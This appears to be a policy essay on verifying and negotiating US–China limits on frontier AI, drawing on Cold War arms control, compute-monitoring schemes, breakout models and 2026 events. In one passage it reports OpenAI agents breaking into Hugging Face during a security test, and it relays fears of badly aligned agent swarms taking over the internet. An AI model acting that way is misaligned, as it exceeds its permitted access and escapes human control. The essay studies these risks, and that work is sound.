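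During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly agreed on limits they could check from a distance. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, give more weight to a change in the missiles. In the early 1960s the Soviet military and space programme used the same boosters and launch sites. By the end of the decade the military missiles were going into underground silos, which made them easy to tell apart from space rockets. The two explanations are compatible, but the first is a reason to develop better sensors for checking AI agreements, and the second is a reason to design AI hardware so that forbidden uses look different from permitted ones.

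The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 needed inspectors because it covered missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could lose track of. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive plants. In the second round it proposed access to a single production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought the risk was acceptable. Soviet leaders had concluded that their military was resisting inspections mainly to conceal waste and incompetence.

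Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political uncertainty inside a rival state, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make an agreement more likely. States that had relied on informal understandings may want a written deal as a hedge, and they settle for light monitoring. States that had expected to be deceived may decide to take a chance on the rival, but demand intensive verification. The INF Treaty seems to fit the second path, because it followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. If she is right, campaigners and diplomats should have a verification plan ready before a change of leadership in Washington or Beijing, because the opportunity for a deal may be short.

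The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off between checking a rival and exposing yourself is clearly a serious obstacle to agreements between major powers, but we can't infer from three chosen cases how often it is the main obstacle.

### Technology that is both civilian and military

AI is harder to classify than a battleship. Vaynman and Volpe sort 24 weapons technologies by distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. A treaty needs more inspections when distinguishability is low, and each inspection reveals more sensitive information when integration is high.

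Technologies with both problems fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". It includes cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since the 1950s and space technology since the 1970s. The only agreement they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has major verification problems. Nuclear technology falls outside the zone because it is isolated. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors have to look inside, but they learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft by doing so.

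Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because only the code would show whether a system was military, and states would fear that giving inspectors access to it would expose many other systems. They suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI instead of what AI they possess. This would make most inspections unnecessary, but they admit that a state could respond only after the damage was done. That response may come too late if people have lost control of an AI system.

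Coe and Vaynman's argument is strongest against a treaty that bans military AI and permits civilian AI. A cap on all large training runs would not require anyone to tell the two apart. In a footnote, they mention an interwar equivalent, a ban on all motor vehicles, which spies could perhaps have checked but which would have meant giving up the vehicles' civilian value. A cap on frontier AI would likewise be easier to check because it is broad, but it would also give up some of AI's civilian value.

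### Checks on chips, data centres and training runs

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, also favours starting with compute, because frontier AI requires it and outsiders can detect it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how two governments with large intelligence services could check each other. The table lists the main options and the secrets each could put at risk.

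| Check | Access it needs | How ready it is | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in declared data centres | Inspectors and cameras on site | Possible now | Exact locations, layout and security |
| Chips that report their own location | No visits, but hardware that resists tampering | Needs better chip security | Rough locations |
| Re-running a sample of declared jobs | Job records, code and data, in a data centre both sides trust | No such data centre exists | Training methods and data, if the centre leaks |
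| Limiting the flow of data between groups of chips | Physical access, but no code | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology | Layout and equipment |
| Testing a model inside a protected part of a chip | The model and the tests, both encrypted | Basic versions soon, perhaps not secure against a state | The model itself, if the protection fails |

Counting chips is the natural starting point, but it does not show what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each data centre keep a register of its jobs and show that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a forbidden training run. Inspectors would also have to visit fairly small sites, because developers can increasingly spread one training run over many locations. Several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly complete a run that is too large for any one group.

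Limits on data flow look promising because they reveal so little. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions need to send out only text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, found in experiments that such limits separate training from ordinary use. The INF sensor worked in a similar way, letting inspectors check one thing while the rest of the factory stayed private.

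Money should not be the main obstacle. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that devices recording traffic between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01 per cent to the centre's cost, and that recording samples of the traffic inside would add about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent.

Trusting the equipment is a harder problem, because a monitoring device attached to every chip would be well suited to spying. Coe and Vaynman note that states can hand monitoring to a neutral third party, which in principle removes the trade-off between checking a rival and exposing themselves. But a rival can infiltrate the third party, as happened in Iraq. Both governments would need to be able to examine the devices and then be sure that nobody had altered them.

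A leak would also give away more with AI than with older weapons. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model, whereas an inspector who memorises the layout of a missile base does not gain the missiles. The state with the better models therefore has more to lose from close inspection. Locations matter less, at least for the largest data centres, because rivals can already see them from space.

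Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many agreements, even very soon, if they accepted enough physical access. They also say that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research first. The methods available earliest tend to be the intrusive ones, so states would have to reveal more about themselves to verify an early agreement than a later one.

### The shrinking time to respond

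Detecting a violation is useful only if the other side still has time to act. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies how that time changes during a pause. It focuses on breakouts, in which one party moves secretly or suddenly to gain the advantage that the agreement forbids.

In his example, a leader and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level, because 81 per cent of its progress initially comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that source runs out as the gap closes.

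Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and compute doubles every six months. The later a follower starts cheating, the more compute it has and the less time it needs to catch up, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

Monitoring has to keep up. Gan measures its intensity, m, as the expected number of discoveries per month if a country is cheating. If the other side has w months to respond, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − exp(−mw). He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 for a breakout that goes unanswered and 1.0 for an open race. Cheating does not pay as long as

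m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)]/w = 0.383/w

Monitoring costs each country 27m, and no country will pay more than it gains from cooperating:

m ≤ (2.5 − 1.0)/27 ≈ 0.0556

Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Monitoring needed (m) | Can cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
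| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

Catch-up time falls below the critical window at month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can hold to month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. A two-month delay in responding brings the date forward to month 10.9, and so does compute that doubles every three months. Adding a verified commitment to equal safety research postpones it to month 25.5.

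Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost. In the previous section's model, however, a large gap made the follower more eager to race. A large gap may therefore make an agreement harder to reach but easier to police.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and took several other inputs from judgements by the AI Futures Project. The general point that more compute shortens the warning time seems much more reliable than any particular month.

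The example is also lenient in some ways. At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring has only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that fears a catastrophe may not accept a 68 per cent chance that a breakout would succeed. To cut that chance to 10 per cent, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring, which is over three times the most they are willing to accept.

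Gan also counts only the financial cost of monitoring and leaves out the harm to security from exposure, which Coe and Vaynman emphasise. If that harm grew with monitoring and was about three quarters as large for each country as the financial cost, no agreement would be possible in Gan's example, even on the first day.

Fear of losing control makes states readier to pause, but it can also weaken the threat that keeps a pause in place, which is that if one country breaks out, the other will start developing again. When Gan puts the risk of catastrophe from a race at 80 per cent, the leader would rather keep waiting than carry out that threat, so at first no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research eventually makes a race less deadly and the threat believable. Cooperation can then hold, but only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

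### Plan A's five-year pause

The most detailed proposal for a long pause is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) names Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as one of its six authors and reports that Vice President JD Vance had read the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. The group's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the authors give Plan A or something similar a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

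In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, and pause in 2035, when AI is at about the level of the best human experts. They resume in 2040, after a pause of 60 months, far longer than the 18.9 or 31.8 months in Gan's example.

The comparison is not quite fair, because Plan A would restrict the chips that a cheating country could use. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the project, describes how both countries would supervise the few companies that design and make AI chips. They would trace an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing chips through sales records and move them to "whitesites", data centres that the other side audits. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. A country that hid the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

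Gan's equations give a rough check on that last figure. In his model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a covert project with 1.5 per cent of a full programme's compute works at about 12 per cent of the full programme's speed. If it started level with the frontier, gained no more chips and learned nothing from outside, it would need almost 12 years to match the full programme's first year of progress. If its hidden compute doubled every six months, it would need about 38 months, well short of a five-year pause. The decade therefore depends on keeping new chips out of hidden sites for years, and probably on keeping new algorithms from leaking. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects and reports that team members had different intuitions about them.

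A country could also cheat openly by expelling the auditors and using every chip in its whitesites. In that case, the growth of compute matters as much as Gan suggests, because the sites would hold far more chips in 2039 than in 2035. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Kokotajlo's answer, which is to let each side destroy the computing power the other has added since the deal. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new chips, or both could build their new data centres in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war.

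Such a switch would greatly reduce the gain from a breakout, but it would also expose each country to its rival far more than any inspection does. By the mid-2030s, much of the economy might run on those data centres. To accept it, a government would have to believe that its rival would never use the switch as a threat in an unrelated dispute, and that no third party could steal it.

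## Persuading leaders: scientists, company heads and officials

Plan A requires two governments to give up a great deal, and neither will consider it unless its leaders think that advanced AI is dangerous and that a deal could work. Few politicians can judge either point themselves, so they depend on people who know the technology. Scientists, company heads and officials can therefore sometimes change what a government wants without paying or threatening it. In the two-state model, they would do this mainly by raising C, the cost a government assigns to losing control.

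### How advice becomes policy

In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise on an issue who share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want governments to adopt. Haas expected these communities to matter most when leaders are unsure what is happening or what their own interests are, and to keep their influence if members take posts inside government. He had seen this in the Mediterranean, where governments that gave ecologists official posts became the keenest supporters of pollution controls, including Algeria, which had at first opposed them.

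Emanuel Adler (1992) applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *The Emergence of Cooperation*. Around 1960, a group of American scientists and strategists argued that two enemies could make war less likely by limiting the weapons that made striking first tempting. Some of them joined the Kennedy administration, and their thinking later spread to Soviet experts and officials. On this account, the experts don't need to start out equally influential in both countries, because one government can adopt an idea and then help teach it to the other.

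Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) examines direct contacts between scientists, especially at the Pugwash conferences, which have brought together researchers from rival states since 1957. He found that scientists rarely had both easy access to policymakers and a large effect on policy. Few outsiders could reach a Soviet leader, but a leader who agreed with them could change policy quickly. American scientists could reach many people in Washington, but then had to win over agencies, the armed forces and Congress.

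To persuade leaders, experts therefore have to agree on a danger, reach the people who decide, and give them a proposal that officials can use. They also need counterparts who can make the same case to the rival government, because a government that is convinced of the danger may keep racing if its rival is not.

Leaders choose their advisers, though, which makes the advice look more influential than it is. A president who already wants an agreement will tend to listen to people who favour one. To judge what the advisers contributed, we need to know what the leader wanted before hearing from them.

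### The Baruch Plan

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August, and urged them to approach the Soviet Union about controlling atomic weapons before anyone had used one. In September the two leaders instead agreed to keep the project secret and to have Bohr watched in case he leaked information to the Russians.

After the war, the American government asked a small board, with Robert Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, to design a system for controlling atomic energy. The board's Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 concluded that inspectors could not reliably detect cheating if each country ran its own uranium plants. It proposed that an international authority own the mines and operate the dangerous plants itself. Any country found running such a plant would then be in violation, whatever the plant's stated purpose. This was a clever answer to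 the problem of telling civilian from military technology, and it still looks better than many later ones.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, added punishments for violators that no member of the UN Security Council could veto. The plan he presented to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying all bombs first and setting up controls afterwards. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect.

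Truman and Stalin had already decided the main question. Truman told Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The scientists changed what Washington offered, but not either leader's priorities. A gentler plan, without the veto clause that people often blame for the failure, might have damaged relations less, but it is hard to imagine Stalin stopping halfway to a bomb while the United States already had several. Like the follower in the two-state model, he was far behind and had little reason to trust the leader.

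### The scientists before the ABM Treaty

Anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems shoot down incoming missiles. At a Pugwash meeting in India in early 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that such defences would make an arms race worse, because the other side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Most of the Soviet participants were unconvinced, because defending their own cities seemed obviously good to them.

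Soviet leaders thought so too. Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected the same argument when the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made it to him in June 1967. A year later the Soviet government agreed to discuss limits on defences as well as on offensive missiles, and on 26 May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty. It allowed each country two defended sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each.

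That reversal is a reason to take the scientists' influence seriously, and some trace of their argument also appears inside the Soviet system. In July 1967 Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the leadership urging it to accept the American offer to give up missile defences. Evangelista credits the scientists' meetings with carrying this reasoning into Soviet policy.

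However, Soviet leaders were also under growing pressure to cap a competition they might lose. The defences around Moscow were expensive and did not work well. The United States decided in September 1967 to build its own defences, and it was developing missiles with several warheads that would make any defence easier to overwhelm.

American leaders did not simply follow scientific advice either. In January 1967 McNamara brought the government's current and former science advisers to President Johnson, and they agreed that a defence against a full Soviet attack would not work. Johnson approved a smaller system anyway. In August 1969, after protests near the planned sites, a Senate amendment to stop the successor system failed by one vote.

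The scientists' advice seems to have changed how Soviet leaders responded to worries they already had. The leaders were anxious about cost and American technology, and they could have responded by building a bigger defence of their own. But the scientists had spent years explaining why a mutual limit would serve the Soviet Union better, so the leaders were already familiar with that option when they needed one.

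### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its research to defence. *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) reconstructs the decision. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, knew Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, from the university and sent him papers on the subject. Meselson argued that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from biological ones, while a successful American programme would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review, and the president's science advisers also recommended ending the programme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option open.

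Nixon was easy to persuade. Critics were attacking him over the use of chemicals in Vietnam, and he wanted a popular gesture towards arms control. He also saw no need for biological weapons as a deterrent, since he expected to answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Britain had already put forward a draft treaty in July 1969, so other states had a text to negotiate over. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972.

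The advice changed American conduct, and Washington destroyed its stockpile without waiting for Moscow. But the Soviet Union signed the convention, which had no inspectors to enforce it, and then secretly expanded its own programme, as President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

Meselson was asking a president to give up something the president thought was nearly worthless. Anyone advising a government on frontier AI has a harder task. His worry about poorer countries also applies to AI, because an expensive AI programme can produce methods that others copy cheaply.

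### From the open letters to Bletchley

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading scientists signed it, as did company heads Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

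Less than a week earlier, those three company heads had met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in Downing Street. In June he announced that Britain would hold the first AI safety summit. Sunak already wanted Britain to be a centre for AI, and a summit would help. But his government's March white paper had proposed no new AI law and paid little attention to extinction, whereas by October he was warning that, in an extreme case, humanity could lose control of AI completely. That shift within seven months suggests that the advocates influenced him, though public alarm over ChatGPT was also growing.

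They had access to leaders. A photograph with ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) shows all three posing with heads of government at Bletchley that November. But they had no proposal for states. The six-month pause was aimed at companies and came with no treaty text or method of checking compliance, and the one-sentence statement named no policy. Governments took the easy steps of setting up institutes to test models and holding more summits.

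Amodei now thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have been a mistake. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, so it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Policymakers were also hard to convince. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI looked to them like the latest consumer app. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding ways to break into software, settled the matter by showing that AI had become a tool of national strategic importance. If he is right, demonstrations persuaded officials more than letters did.

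Scientists have also been building an AI equivalent of the Pugwash conferences. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. In Beijing in March 2024, the researchers proposed, among other limits, that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. American company heads called for limits on self-improving AI two and a half years later.

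### Lobbying legislators

ControlAI, a British campaign group, concentrates on members of parliament. Its staff explain the risk of losing control of superintelligence and ask each legislator to support binding rules for the most powerful systems. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), Leticia García Martínez reported that she had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians in about half a year and that very few were well informed about the subject. In December 2025, The Guardian reported that more than 100 parliamentarians had joined the campaign, including former defence secretary Des Browne.

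That is a good result for a small organisation, but a small share of a Parliament with more than 1,400 members in its two houses. It had also not led to a law by the end of 2025. Labour had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, before most of these briefings, but had not introduced a bill. The campaigners were mostly asking ministers to keep an existing promise, and we can't tell from the supporters they gathered whether ministers felt any pressure to keep it.

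Companies have had more success. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI developers to disclose more about their safety practices. These laws cannot bind China, and legislators do not negotiate treaties. But the laws can still make a treaty easier to reach, because a government that already regulates its own developers would give up less by signing, and in many countries legislators would vote on ratification.

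### The slowdown calls of September 2026

Anthropic had called for something similar on 4 June in its report *When AI Builds Itself*. The report warned that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and asked the major laboratories to slow down or pause, according to Fudan University (2026). Anthropic conceded that a company pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, as The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* recounts. It wanted leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, and offered the treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* described the proposal as short on specifics.

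Pressure then built from inside the companies. Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self improvement* that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning.

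In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

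Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

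For that last part he set out a ladder of possible agreements, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes:

1. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons.
2. Tests for dangerous abilities before release, perhaps through a global standards body.
3. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

The top rung would be a full pause. The lowest resembles Nixon's decision, since it asks governments to give up something they have little wish to do, and it would leave the race mostly unchanged. The speed limit would matter far more for preventing loss of control, and Amodei argues that slowing AI progress from extremely fast to somewhat fast would sacrifice little strategic advantage. That seems plausible if both countries slow down. But a speed limit might be harder to check than a pause, because outsiders cannot easily observe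 how quickly a laboratory's AI is improving its own successors.

Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay within hours, and *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists Hassabis among those who had agreed by that night. Not every endorsement came with a specific commitment. Altman also promised access for outside evaluators, but Musk's first response was only "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days before the essay appeared.

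Many people suspected commercial motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fudan University makes a similar point about June, when Anthropic called for a pause days after reportedly filing for its share offering. Musk also had an interest, because Anthropic rents a great deal of data-centre capacity from him. But OpenAI put off its own share offering for the year while it worked on safety. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) describes meeting developers privately some months earlier and coming away believing that their concern was genuine.

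Outsiders cannot know what Amodei privately believes, but they can look at who would gain from his plan. He writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and he wants to keep the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Everyone would therefore slow down in their present order, which suits the leaders and gives everyone behind them a reason to object. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic, and Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller developer Cohere, has also raised concentration of power as an objection. Beijing made much the same complaint. China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook, according to ABC News' *A global AI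 safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

Amodei had reason to say this, because an American audience would probably have dismissed a proposal that let China catch up. But the words that reassured Washington also made it harder for anyone in Beijing to argue his case. By contrast, the Pugwash scientists could present a limit on missile defences as good for both countries, which made it much easier for Sakharov to recommend it.

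The proposal also needed more detail. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains about pacing that "No one knows what that means", and warns that policymakers will rush to adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody works one out in advance. Wagman suggests that states negotiate when to slow down instead of how fast to go. They would agree on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on which work must then slow or stop. This might be easier to sign, because neither side would have to give up anything immediately. But the hardest argument, about whether a warning sign has appeared, would then come when both governments are most tempted to deny it.

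### What was already planned

The Trump–Xi summit opened in Washington on 24 September, twelve days after the essay, but the timing is weak evidence that the essay led to it. Trump had announced in November 2025 that he would visit Beijing and that Xi would make a state visit later in 2026. China had also already chosen Shenzhen to host the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2026. The two governments had discussed AI before, too. American and Chinese officials held talks about it in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

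At the September summit, the two governments set up a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a follow-up in November. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the label Trump prefers. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. China had used nearly the same words in its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, so he did not need to be persuaded of this in 2026.

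Company heads can most plausibly claim some influence over the incident channel. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that OpenAI had called for secure channels between governments to share emerging threats, and that Altman and other executives attended the state dinner. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face had also briefed the UN Security Council the day before the summit opened. But the Hugging Face attack gave both governments an obvious reason to want such a channel even without the executives' advocacy. That advocacy may well have moved AI up the agenda or helped decide what went into the announcement, but it did not bring the two leaders together.

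### A president with other advisers

Trump resisted a slowdown throughout. Two days after the essay, he wrote that the United States was "leading China, and all others". He also heard from people who disagreed with Amodei, including Huang, whose company sells the chips used in the AI race.

Experts can persuade a leader to race as easily as to stop, and the argument for racing is simpler to make. In October 1949, the government's scientific advisory committee on nuclear weapons, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. Other physicists, notably Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, pressed for it. Truman is said to have asked his advisers whether the Soviet Union could build one. They said it could, and in January 1950 he decided to go ahead. Amodei's own writing contains both arguments. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei asserts the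 danger of a Chinese lead without showing how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. A president who already wants to race could accept the essay's argument for racing and ignore the rest.

Trump did roughly that on 29 September, when he signed an accord with six companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to webindia123's *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026). The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The company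 heads had asked for rules that would hold all of them back together, but they mostly got permission to supervise themselves. By 2 October Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, a week after agreeing to a dialogue on it, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump shifted again, though not far. He said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). He also said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Washington had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting. The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military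 decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This sounds much broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But the 2024 understanding appeared in an official American statement, while neither government's written account of the Shenzhen meeting mentioned the new agreement. Neither side has explained how the new agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

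The 2026 talks reached only the first step on the five-step scale, since the governments have announced no negotiations on a binding text. Even that progress depends heavily on Trump's changing views. Evangelista found that a Soviet leader who accepted an argument could turn it into policy quickly, and something similar may be true of a president who makes decisions as personally as Trump does. But such a president can also drop the argument within a week, and advocates who have convinced only him would then have little left.

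### Asking others to slow down

Amodei (2026) returned to the subject on 30 November with a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mostly discusses American legislation, and applauds the incident channel in a footnote. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and resume if negotiations failed.

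In the two-state model, pausing alone can leave a state worse off, and the follower may use the pause to catch up. A short pause is much less risky, though, and Beijing would learn more from it than from another essay.

Beijing has so far seen mixed evidence of American restraint. Altman said in September that OpenAI was slowing its development. Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as the year before, according to an outside assessment covered in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). In his November essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that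 six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability. The waiting periods would then delay Anthropic by 84 days at most, and by less if it could do other useful work in the meantime.

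## Public pressure: opinion, protest and votes

Public pressure might hold a government to a position when private persuasion cannot. A president who drops an expert's argument loses little except the expert's approval. If voters want the same thing as the expert, the president's party could also lose seats.

### From worry to a treaty

Opinion has to pass through several stages before it affects a treaty, and it can fail at any of them:

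1. Concern: people have to see a danger and connect it with something a treaty could limit. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may want retraining instead of a cap on compute.
2. Salience, or how much people care about an issue compared with others: a voter who worries about AI may still choose a candidate because of food prices.
3. Organisation: campaigners have to agree on a demand and get people to meetings, marches and polling stations.
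4. Cost to leaders: a politician has to fear losing office or reputation. Trump cannot run for a third term, so the electoral cost falls mostly on other Republicans.
5. Negotiating position: the government has to offer or accept something new. It may prefer a speech, a summit or a domestic law that calms people down.

Even then, the rival government still has to agree.

A leader can safely ignore a large majority if the issue has low salience for that majority. Suppose that 64 per cent of voters want a pause in AI development and 12 per cent oppose it. If 3 per cent of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, a leader who refuses a pause loses 1.9 per cent of the electorate. If 20 per cent of the opponents would change their vote, perhaps because their jobs depend on AI, a leader who agrees to a pause loses 2.4 per cent.

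### Fallout and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Radioactive fallout landed on Marshall Islanders and on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the crew died that September. By August 1955 more than 30 million people in Japan had signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

Fallout also reached people who lived nowhere near a test site. Rain brought down strontium-90, which cows passed on in their milk and the body absorbs much as it absorbs calcium. From late 1958, scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected baby teeth to measure how much of it children had absorbed. Parents could object to this contamination without understanding nuclear strategy.

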